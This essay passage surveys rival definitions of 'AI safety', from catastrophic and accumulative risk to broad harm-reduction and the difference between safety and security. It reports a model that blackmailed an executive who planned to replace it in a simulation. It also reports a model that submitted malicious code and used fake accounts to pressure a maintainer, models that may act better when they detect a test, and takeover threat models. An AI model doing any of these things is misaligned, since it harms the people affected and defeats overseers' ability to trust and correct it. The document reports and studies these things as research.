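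Neglect matters because one more researcher usually achieves more in a field with few researchers than in a crowded one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only a few papers directly about existential risk in their review. But the field is less neglected than it was. AlgorithmWatch puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million, which is small beside the billions that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have invested in the leading AI companies. Neglect is still a poor basis for defining AI safety, because a large enough increase in funding would change the term's meaning.

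Someone who accepts all four premises has a reason to work on catastrophe first, but that isn't by itself a reason to reserve the word "safety" for it. Doctors treat a heart attack before a sprained ankle, but treating both is medicine. To justify the narrower use of the word, an advocate also has to claim that sharing it would draw money and attention away from catastrophe. Critics make the reverse claim, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm.

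### Decisive and accumulative risk

The argument so far depends on being able to tell catastrophic risks from everyday ones. Kasirzadeh makes this harder by distinguishing two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently cripples it. The usual account relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would have reason to harm people even without malice, because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and because their bodies contain atoms it could use. Staying switched on and gathering resources would help with almost any goal, so designers can't avoid the problem just by choosing a harmless one.

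Accumulative risk is the possibility that many smaller harms gradually weaken a society's resilience, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh takes the steps in this process from systems analysis. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connected systems and grows as they react to one another. Past a certain threshold, a small further disturbance changes the whole system. A trading error can spread through financial markets this way, as can the failure of one power station through an electrical grid.

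Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the promised new ones have not appeared in large numbers. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into smart mirrors and refrigerators, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Mass surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves in case someone is watching. A functioning society could deal with any one of these problems, but together they leave it with little money, trust or shared information for dealing with the next crisis. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

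A thought experiment can show that a path to catastrophe is conceivable, but it is little evidence of how likely that path is. If the path is possible, though, the catastrophic conception of safety can't be cleanly separated from concern about other harms. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, told CNN that his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, some of the harms that ethics researchers study could be early stages of the catastrophe Hinton fears.

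She doesn't claim that every social harm is an existential risk, and she leaves open where the critical threshold lies. This makes the catastrophic conception of safety hard to apply. One stolen medical record won't bring down a civilisation, but millions of stolen records might help to destroy people's trust in hospitals and governments, and nobody knows how to work out in advance which thefts belong to "safety" and which to ordinary crime.

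#### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues, including David Krueger, describe a related danger that does not require a collapse. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. About 60% of US GDP goes to labour, and about 70% is consumer spending. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and to listen to them.

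Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly every job. Firms that replace their workers outcompete firms that don't. Wages shrink, so people's spending has less influence on what the economy makes. The government gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits, so it has less reason to care what citizens want. Voters could try to stop this, but the companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

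Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment from a harsher, absolute form. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, through government payments or shares in companies, but nearly all economic activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy appears to be booming. Either outcome can happen without anyone intending it, even if each AI system does just what its owner asks, so they think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions won't be enough.

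*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups this scenario with accumulative risk under "gradual loss of control". Much of the remedy it proposes is to manage how AI enters society and make sure that people's social and economic needs are met. Few people would expect a discussion of catastrophe to include these measures, which are labour and welfare policy.

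Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would notice a slide towards disaster and fight back. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes things worse and for picturing a society that puts up no serious opposition. Historically, new technologies have provoked movements, counter-movements and open conflict. People act on what they expect as well as on what has happened, which is why a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail.

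Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they argue that pressure in one part of society weakens the defences in another. Jedlička is right that this effect isn't enough to make the outcome likely. His own argument isn't very reassuring, though, because he expects some of the worst disruption to come from conflict over AI before the most advanced systems arrive.

### How the community forms its beliefs

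The most detailed outside account of the people who hold the catastrophic conception is by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They ask how the community develops and maintains itself through social, intellectual and organisational practices. To answer this, they examined four kinds of activity:

- online community-building, through web forums and career advice
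- forecasts of how AI will develop
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions

They conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas are existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions). The community's activities reinforce one another. The authors imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and chooses a career in reducing AI risk. She later builds language models at a technology company and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evening. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations carry the ideas with them.

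Money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped. In 2022 he funded many such projects through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix that some of the grants paid for computer science professors to skip a semester of teaching, and that some of these professors regarded the money as an ordinary grant and never asked about the ideas behind it. She also described forum posts advising people not to mention a project's links to effective altruism, and contrasted this with the disclosures that accompany tobacco-funded research.

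Ahmed is not a neutral observer, since in the same conversation she warned policymakers against the "manufactured urgency" of AI safety. Her study also doesn't examine other communities, so it can't show that this one is unusually closed. Roytburg and Miller found that ethics researchers, too, collaborate mostly within their own group. Knowing how people came to a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. Climate change is real even if a student first hears about it from a campus club.

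The field's insularity is harder to dispute. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its baggage. Insularity matters more here than in most fields because so much of the case for existential risk rests on judgement. If forecasters read the same forums and talk to the same colleagues, ten matching forecasts may provide little more evidence than one.

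### Who holds it and who rejects it

By May 2023 the fear had spread well beyond this community. That month the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement showed that the concern was respectable. It contained no argument, probability or policy, which is partly why so many people could sign it, and nothing in it ruled out using "safety" for smaller harms.

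The clearest recent statement came at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* advertises the series as a chance for the public to hear leading "AI safety researchers", and Christiano began the first lecture with the risk of an AI takeover, which he called high within the next three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", as humans do now, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. Wells reports that Christiano thought many people would probably die, and that even if they didn't, a takeover would end human self-determination. Christiano put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

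Christiano also told the audience that the most likely cause of death for most of them was "an AI accident". He meant the whole transition to a world that AI controls, though a safety engineer might take the phrase to mean a crashed car or a missed scan.

Hinton, who hosted the event, admitted that he had spent his career assuming it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Hinton now thinks superintelligence is closer than he had believed and that nobody knows how to control it. He compared human oversight of such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult".

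A week later, on a podcast, Christiano called for AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security, because thieves could steal the methods and race ahead. Constantin reports that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share this view. His position on OpenAI's board makes the warning harder to dismiss as an outsider's, but it doesn't show that the board agrees with him.

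Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept the danger and count work on catastrophic risks as AI safety. They object only to restricting the term to that work. Others think the field should not be organised around catastrophic risk. Jenna Burrell, a social scientist who spoke to Hendrix alongside Ahmed, would go back to applying AI to one specific problem at a time. She argued that people have a much better chance of understanding and controlling a tool that only diagnoses disease than one meant to answer every question.

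The most developed alternative is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, over decades, with people in control throughout. New abilities can appear quickly, but hospitals, banks and armies take a long time to adopt them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that the paperclip machine would never get near real power, because a system that took its instructions so literally would fail at small jobs first, and nobody would then trust it with a large one. They prefer policies that make society more resilient to many kinds of shock, and they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies because that would create single points of failure.

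Deception is the weak point in this argument, because a system that behaves well in small jobs in order to get large ones would pass the test Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. They know this, and they class catastrophe from misaligned AI as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They think further research and observation could settle the question.

### Is the risk still speculative?

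Researchers have since made some of those observations. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces. In one test, a model had access to company emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and they knew of no such case in real use.

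A year later, in July 2026, an Anthropic model being evaluated by the UK AI Security Institute acted outside a simulation. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The fake accounts are the "sock puppets" in Field's title. In Toronto, Christiano cited the incident as an example of a model that "ran into humans as an obstacle".

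It is no longer speculation that a capable model will sometimes deceive or coerce people who are in the way of its goal. Until recently, that claim rested largely on thought experiments about paperclips. The other half of the argument, that AI will become capable enough to matter, has also gained support. Christiano told the podcast that he changed his mind partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

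A takeover would require much more than the models did in these cases, where they were pursuing tasks or goals that people had given them or reacting to a threat of replacement in a scenario built to provoke them. A decisive catastrophe would probably require a system that kept a harmful goal for a long time, hid it from its testers, and then defeated everyone who tried to stop it, including people with their own AI systems. Christiano said that the field had seen roughly what one would expect "shortly before something really bad" happened. He may be right, but one would expect much the same if the models were reckless in ways that their makers could learn to correct.

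Better test results won't easily show which of these readings is right. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also more often produced statements that they were being tested. The attacks may have declined because the models behave better, or only because they recognise tests more reliably.

These incidents provide little evidence about gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every model obeyed its owner. Evidence of it would appear in economic statistics, for example as a lasting fall in workers' share of income. Kulveit and colleagues describe that share as remarkably stable for over a century.

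## Safety as the reduction of every harm

A lasting fall in workers' share of income would worry both people who fear gradual disempowerment and people who think wages are too low. Under the broad conception of AI safety, researchers who try to prevent that fall belong to the same field, whichever concern they have.

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defended this conception in the journal Philosophical Studies in 2025. By their definition, a research project is AI safety research if and only if it "aims to prevent or reduce the harms caused by AI systems". The definition covers harms of any size, whenever they occur, and research by any method. It includes both work to stop a chatbot from insulting a religious minority and work to stop it from explaining how to make a nerve agent. A project that doesn't aim to prevent or reduce such harms isn't AI safety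 research, however valuable it is.

### What researchers profess and what they do

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that some AI safety researchers endorse this definition but don't follow it in practice. In philosophers' terms, people's "manifest" concept is the one they believe they are using, and their "operative" concept is the one they apply when making decisions. Suppose a company says it promotes people on merit, but it nearly always promotes whoever has worked there longest. Its manifest concept of a deserving employee is based on merit, and its operative concept is based on seniority.

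*Solutions for frontier AI safety* looks like a case of this. It describes AI safety as a field that deals with "harms arising from AI systems across their lifecycle", which is close to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. But its title restricts the subject to frontier AI, and it says that existing rules can't deal with extreme or catastrophic risks.

Evidence of this kind is weak. A surgeon who writes only about hearts doesn't deny that dermatologists practise medicine. Stronger evidence that people use a narrower concept would be decisions that exclude people, such as a conference rejecting a good paper on bias because the organisers didn't consider bias a safety problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini rely mainly on how researchers and organisations describe their field.

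### What the concept is for

They use conceptual engineering rather than a count of who uses the term in which way. Conceptual engineering means working out what a concept ought to be, given what people need it for. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they voted for a definition of "planet" that left out Pluto. They knew most people called Pluto a planet but wanted a category that was useful for astronomy.

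Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the concept of AI safety to serve two purposes. The first is to explain why the field's central research belongs together. This isn't obvious, because one researcher writes philosophy about whether any intelligent agent would have reason to seek power, another builds software that flags unusual inputs, and both say they work on AI safety. The second is to help reduce the harm that AI does. They grant that a definition doesn't directly injure anyone, but people's idea of a field influences which projects get funded and which experts governments consult.

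Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the catastrophic conception fails the first purpose because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Methods for making a model resist deliberately misleading inputs, or for interpreting what happens inside it, apply to small harms as well as large ones. The harms also have common causes. For example, a language model can write both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained such material. And many feared catastrophes, such as a permanent loss of political power, seem to them to be larger versions of harms that social researchers already study.

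Their criticism applies to a strong version of the engineering conception, in which work counts as AI safety only to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering. That version would exclude philosophical work on power-seeking and proposals to require licences for training very large models. Someone can accept all of their criticism and still advise AI companies to write safety cases.

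Harding and Kirk-Giannini then claim that any narrower definition would separate research that belongs together, and that any wider one would take in projects with nothing to unite them. The failure of two rival definitions is weak support for so general a claim. Amodei and colleagues' 2016 definition, which covers accidents from badly designed systems, is narrower than theirs, yet it unites the five problems in that paper more closely than "reducing harm" does, because in all five a machine does something its designer didn't want. Leaving misuse out of the field has drawbacks, but it doesn't make the field less unified.

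Defining a field by its researchers' aims is also awkward. If two engineers run the same experiment, one to protect patients and the other to win customers, only the first is doing AI safety research by that definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini raise much the same objection to the catastrophic conception. If two papers report similar experiments on a current model, only the one that connects its results to future systems would count as safety research.

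### Three imagined research communities

Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three communities to test the definitions against the second purpose. In the "Safe Scenario", researchers rank projects by how much harm from AI they expect each to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing it. In the "Catastrophic Scenario", researchers and governments do the same but consider only catastrophic harm from future systems. In the "Engineering Scenario", every harm matters, but researchers favour projects that use engineering methods, and governments consult engineers.

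They argue that the Safe Scenario would probably reduce harm the most, because the other two communities give some projects lower priority before asking how much good they would do. They also argue that methods are much easier to test on systems that already exist. In the Catastrophic Scenario, a researcher who experiments on a current model also has to argue that the lessons will carry over to future ones, and the people who make that argument are mostly those who already share the community's outlook. They also worry that companies in this scenario could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting rules for the products they sell now. In the Engineering Scenario, they worry that a company could be diligent about hazard analysis but neglect the dangers of autonomous agents, for which traditional safety engineering has no precedent.

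The comparison is lopsided because the description of the communities nearly guarantees the result. Researchers who correctly rank every project by its effect on harm can't do worse at reducing harm than researchers who consider only some projects. But adopting a definition doesn't enable anyone to rank projects correctly. A real community with a broad definition might spend its money on whichever harm was in the news. And if a community has a narrow definition, another community may still be working on the other harms under a different name and with its own money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore also need to show that a narrow definition of "AI safety" takes money and influence away from people outside it. Imagined cases can't establish this, because it depends on how funders and governments behave.

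Their practical advice is easier to accept than the argument for it:

- Research on social harms and research on catastrophic harms should appear at the same conferences, and researchers should start new conferences if the existing ones can't take both.
- Funders should consider projects that don't mention catastrophe.
- AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.
- Researchers who study toxic language should follow mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal parts do. Those who study deception by AI should learn from social research on misinformation.

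Some of this was already under way. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI became a nonprofit in November 2024, according to its affiliate CDAC Network, and its first conference drew thousands of people to Paris three months later. *IASEAI’2026 Conference*, from the German AI research centre DFKI, describes a second meeting in Paris, where DFKI researchers held a workshop on working across disciplines.

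Companies have merged teams too, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini might not welcome every such merger. *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its trust and safety team.

### When people disagree about the numbers

People who worry about extinction may fear that work to prevent it would lose its priority in the Safe Scenario. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. Work on catastrophic risks would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it doesn't.

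An invented example shows how much depends on that suspicion. A funder can pay for one of two projects. The first would fix some hospital software and certainly save 100 lives. The second would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills 100 million people by one hundredth of its current value, for example from 10% to 9.9%. The expected number of lives the second project saves is the current chance of the catastrophe, times one hundredth, times 100 million.

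| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected lives saved by the second project | Better project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | The second, by a factor of 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Neither |
| 1 in a million | 1 | The first, by a factor of 100 |

Three funders could accept the broad conception and follow the same rule, yet each reach a different one of the three conclusions. The funder who believes in the 10% chance would spend the money much as people in the Catastrophic Scenario would. The figure of one hundredth is also a guess, and is probably harder to check than the effect of repairing hospital software.

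Agreement about probabilities wouldn't be enough either, because harms differ in kind. Somebody has to decide how many unfair loan refusals are as bad as one death, or whether any number is. People also disagree about whether some outcomes are harms. When a supermarket replaces its cashiers with machines, the cashiers lose their jobs and the customers may pay less. In early 2024, Google's Gemini model depicted America's founding fathers as Black. Some people saw harm in the inaccuracy, while others worried more about image generators that show only white faces.

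Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge part of this difficulty in a footnote. In their view, safety researchers largely assume that an outcome is harmful and that people can tell when it has occurred, and research that questions those assumptions often falls outside the field. Their conception therefore depends on a list of harms from another source, so the disagreement about what "AI safety" means becomes a disagreement about which harms to include.

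Under the broad conception, someone has to show that a project on extinction is worth more than one on hospital software, which nobody has to do in a community that already defines safety as the prevention of extinction. Even people who are confident that work on catastrophic risks would win this comparison have a reason to want the comparison made openly.

### Specialists

Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti, a technology journalist at Semafor, that he wanted separate names for keeping AI from killing everyone and for making banks' AI systems lend fairly. He thought it usually wiser "to think about different problems differently". Albergotti agreed, and doubted that any one agency or profession could deal with every effect of AI.

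Fearnley and Habli give more detailed reasons for keeping some boundaries. Separate fields make it easier to decide who should prevent a given harm and who is to blame afterwards. They also let researchers fit their methods to the problem. If people count every good property of a system as "safety", it is hard to see when making the system safer has made it worse in another respect.

A field can therefore have good reasons to exclude a project, such as differences in the expertise the work requires or in how openly its results can be shared. To test whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus, a company needs biologists and has to keep some of the results secret. Testing whether a lending program treats women fairly requires loan records and people who know discrimination law, and the results are most useful in public. These differences are a good reason to have two teams. The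 size of a possible harm is a worse reason, because the same filter may have to block both a slur and a recipe for poison. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that a division between "ethics" and "safety" often reflects the history of two communities more than the skills the work requires.

One intermediate position extends safety engineering to some further harms but not all. In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley et al. (2025) would add psychological harm to the traditional list of physical harms. They point to social media, where evidence of psychological harm led governments to write new rules. But they would leave out systemic harms, because these pose "intractable practical challenges for current safety methodologies". Their examples of systemic harm include discrimination in judicial decisions, racial bias in access to healthcare, and the erosion of democratic norms.

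Harding and Kirk-Giannini would presumably object that the available methods shouldn't decide which harms matter. But an engineer who signs a safety case has to estimate the harms it covers. The hospital in the earlier example could count its missed scans, whereas nobody knows how to calculate one chatbot's share of a country's declining trust in elections. Some systemic harms are easier to measure. A hospital can check for racial bias by comparing how often its software misses urgent scans in Black and white patients.

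### Safety on whose terms

Harding and Kirk-Giannini joined an existing campaign. In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in Science. In a passage that Albergotti quotes, they argued that, without restraints, people who want money or power use digital technology in ways that damage democracy, human rights and social justice. In their view, making AI safe therefore has to include protecting those values.

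Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* presents the *Science* article as a case against a narrow technical approach and for a "sociotechnical" one, in which researchers study an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. In the hospital, a technical researcher might reduce the software's error rate, while a sociotechnical researcher would also ask why so few doctors were on duty that the label "routine" was treated as a diagnosis.

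That November, Lazar helped organise a meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). He later commented on a draft of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's paper, so the two arguments aren't fully independent.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, made a similar case to the UK government before its 2023 summit. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, sorted the harms that a global safety regime might cover into four kinds:

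- Accidental harms come from systems that fail or behave unexpectedly. A self-driving car crashes, or a program that sifts job applications discriminates.
- Misuse harms come from people with bad intentions, such as someone who uses a chatbot to produce misinformation.
- Supply chain harms come from making the system. They include bad working conditions, damage to the environment, and the improper use of personal data or copyrighted work.
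- Structural harms come from changes to society, such as a market that a few companies dominate or the combined effect of misinformation on democratic institutions.

The wording of Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition leaves it unclear whether supply chain harms count. If a company underpays the workers who label its training data, the harm occurs before there is a working AI system to cause it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini probably mean to include such cases, since they refer elsewhere to the outcomes of developing AI as well as using it.

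Matt Davies and Michael Birtwistle defend this breadth by comparing AI with medicines, air travel and food. They argue that people expect safety in those fields to support public trust and protect things they value, and one of their examples is the question "Will food stay affordable?" The example works against them, because food safety inspectors check kitchens for bacteria and don't check prices, although both matter to people who need food.

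Their question "safety for whom, and from what?" is more persuasive. Pornographic deepfakes mostly hurt women, and poor labour practices in AI supply chains mostly hurt low-income workers in the Global South. A committee with no one from either group could easily rank both problems near the bottom without meaning to be unfair. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safe Scenario also needs an answer to this question, because someone has to rank the harms.

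Davies and Birtwistle also warned that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would exclude every existing AI system from international rules. That fear was reasonable in September 2023, but it is less so now that evaluators have seen a current model attack a real software project, and people who worry about catastrophe are among those most concerned with existing systems. Their other argument, that a broad definition needn't take anything away from work on extreme risks, has held up better. They said that testing systems before release and holding developers accountable would help with many kinds of harm. Different harms require different tests, but a regulator with the power to require one test can usually require another.

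### Too wide, or too political

In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), a collection of academics' reactions to the summit, John Tasioulas seemed to welcome, if grudgingly, the way the summit's declaration stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". He hoped this amounted to an admission that the focus on existential risk had been too restrictive, but he also wondered whether "safety" was simply a word neutral enough for rival factions to unite around. He said the hard work of turning the values into regulation remained to be done and needed democratic participation.

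In the same collection, Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, made the opposite complaint, that the summit had defined safety narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism, and had in effect ignored a decade of research on the harms of existing systems. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Tasioulas was describing the declaration's text and Mittelstadt the summit's focus on frontier AI. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's terms, the governments had a broad manifest concept of safety and a narrow operative one.

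Nelson told Albergotti that the broad meaning came first. She said that academic researchers, and then companies' trust and safety teams, had always understood safety broadly, and that the new UK institute was trying to narrow it. The broad meaning did come first for online platforms, but the phrase "AI safety" spread mainly among people worried about superintelligence and accidents.

A more practical worry is that a wide definition turns safety into a partisan cause. In March 2024 a committee that advises the White House on AI held a panel on what the term should include. One attendee told Albergotti that the broader meaning combined content moderation, which is inherently political, with nonpolitical efforts to keep AI from helping people make biological weapons. If conservatives came to regard all of it as "woke AI", the work to prevent weapons could lose support too. Yudkowsky suspected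 that researchers on AI bias were deliberately trying to take over the vocabulary and so "kill anti-extinction efforts". He called this a guess, and nothing in Albergotti's article supports it.

David Krueger thinks something like the attendee's fear has come true. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have used AI safety's association with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He says this was easy because racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on language models. He isn't sure how well the tactic has worked. He also notes that later studies found models biased against conservatives, which gives both parties a reason to care about bias.

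American voters, at least, haven't divided neatly by party over regulating AI:

- Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favour it.
- In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little, including majorities of Republicans, Democrats and independents.
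- AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The institute campaigns on the subject, and people asked whether they agree with a statement tend to say yes.

These polls are evidence against the idea that the whole subject has become partisan, but they provide little evidence about whether a wide definition reduces political support, because none of the figures measures support for a law that covers both racial bias and biological weapons. Politicians can also disagree about a term while their voters agree about the policy.

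The broad conception has critics on the left as well. Brian Chen, policy director of the American research organisation Data & Society, warned campaigners for workers' and civil rights against accepting the label even when it covered their concerns, in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (2023). He expected "safety" to turn questions about power into administrative tasks such as audits, standards and reports. He takes a precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa: the Truman administration's promise of a "right to safety" for Black Americans facing white mobs. Officials defined the danger as "lawless" violence. According to Murakawa, this made police violence look legitimate, and reformers ended up modernising police forces instead of limiting them.

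The same could happen with AI, though one historical parallel can't show that it will. Suppose a warehouse uses cameras and software to time its workers' every movement. An auditor could confirm that the software is accurate, secure and equally strict with men and women. But the workers might object to being watched this closely at all, and the audit wouldn't address that objection. Defenders of the broad conception can answer that constant surveillance is itself a harm, but they are then relying on the list of harms again, and the employer may disagree about what belongs on it.

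### What even this conception leaves out

Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that their definition is trivially broad and name several kinds of ethical work on AI that it excludes.

Some of that work concerns power and legitimacy. If a mayor hands a city's planning decisions to an AI system without asking the council or the voters, residents can ask who gave the mayor the right to do this, even if the system decides every case as well as the old officials did. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think such questions don't fit naturally into the language of harm. But Lazar and Nelson treat threats to democracy as a safety issue, and the Ada Lovelace Institute counts unequal power as a structural harm. Tasioulas's complaint about "all values" therefore applies more to Lazar and Nelson's view and the Institute's than to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's.

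This definition also leaves out justice for people whom AI has already harmed. If a biased program rejects a woman's job application, correcting the program protects later applicants but does nothing for her. She may want compensation, an apology or an explanation that she can use to challenge the decision. Researchers who work on such explanations often aim to help people like her understand and appeal decisions, and their work needn't improve the program. Compensation can make employers more careful, but she would deserve it even if the employer had gone out of business and could never harm anyone again.

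The definition also excludes work on AI's benefits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the example of research into new forms of political representation that technology might make possible. A team that uses AI to discover an antibiotic isn't doing safety research either, because the harm it reduces comes from bacteria rather than from AI.

This last exclusion matters when deciding whether to use AI at all. If a hospital doesn't buy scan-sorting software, the software will never cause harm there. But if the software would have found collapsed lungs sooner, some patients who might have lived will die, and their deaths won't count as harms caused by an AI system. A manager who considered only AI safety, even in the broad conception, would have no reason to buy the software.

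## How security differs from safety

Suppose the manager buys the software anyway, and a criminal breaks into the hospital's network. He alters the scans so that the software labels every urgent one "routine", then demands money to stop. The software is still as accurate as ever on unaltered scans. Engineers usually call a missed scan a safety problem if it results from a fault or an honest mistake, and a security problem if somebody causes it on purpose.

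According to Mühlberg's *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022), the fundamental difference is that security involves an intelligent and malicious adversary, who can act outside the limits the system's designers considered. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) makes the same division, using safety requirements for accidental harm and security requirements for attacks.

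Another way to distinguish safety from security is by the direction of the harm. Safety concerns harm that a system does to its surroundings, while security concerns harm that the surroundings do to the system. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, takes this distinction from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby.

The two tests often give the same result, but they differ on misuse. A poisoner who asks a chatbot for a lethal dose acts on purpose, so the first test classes the case as security. But the poisoner does nothing to the chatbot, and the harm goes outwards to the victim, so the second test classes it as safety. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed how people use the two words and found, in *The SEMA referential framework*, that the meanings also vary between branches of engineering.

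### Why an attacker changes the arithmetic

Engineers can estimate many failure rates from past use, because the causes of most accidents, such as storms, don't respond to precautions. But attackers look for the weakest point in a system. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a failure with a one-in-a-million chance of happening by accident might happen every time for an attacker who controls the conditions.

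Suppose the hospital's software has 100 hidden faults. Each fault makes the software mislabel urgent scans that contain a particular pattern of specks, and each pattern occurs by chance in one urgent scan in a million. The hospital takes 200 urgent scans a year.

| Hidden faults | Urgent scans missed by accident | Urgent scans missed if an attacker knows one fault and can alter every scan |
|---|---|---|
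| 100 | 1 in 50 years | 200 a year |
| 1 | 1 in 5,000 years | 200 a year |

Removing 99 of 100 faults cuts the accidental risk by 99% but gives no protection against someone who knows the last one. The work still helps, since the last fault may be hard to find and the attacker also has to get into the network. But the hospital can't estimate the chance of an attack from its past records, because that chance depends on what the attacker stands to gain and may rise on the day somebody publishes the fault.

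Qi and colleagues describe the difference as one between two mathematical problems. Let L(θ, x) be the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with settings θ performs on an input x. For safety, designers typically look for the settings that make the average loss small over the inputs the model is likely to meet:

min over θ of E[L(θ, x)]

For security, they assume that an attacker can change the input by some amount δ and will choose the most damaging change, so they minimise the loss after that change:

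min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ)]

Security and safety can conflict. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately altered inputs, makes the model harder to fool but can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. A hospital that used it could get software that is harder for a criminal to manipulate but fails to detect disease in more patients.

Testers also have to measure security differently, by the success of the best attack rather than the average. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested how easily an attacker could hijack the Chinese model GLM 5.2. It started with 31 public attacks, used one set of cases to find the best attack for each model, task and route, and then measured that attack's success on another set. If 30 attacks always failed and one always worked, the average success rate would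 be about 3%, but the rate by this method would be 100%. CAISI advises testers to keep adapting their attacks, because a system that withstands the known ones may fall to a new one.

### Three meanings of "AI security"

"AI security" can refer to at least three things:

- Protecting AI systems from attack, for example by stopping a criminal from corrupting a model or stealing the data behind it.
- Protecting people from attackers who use AI, for example by training bank staff to recognise a cloned voice.
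- Protecting the state, for example by watching for a rival army's use of AI.

A draft guide to AI and cybersecurity from NIST, the American standards agency, covers three separate subjects. In its slides on the guide, NIST calls two of them "securing AI in the enterprise" and "protecting the enterprise from AI". The third is the use of AI to defend computer networks.

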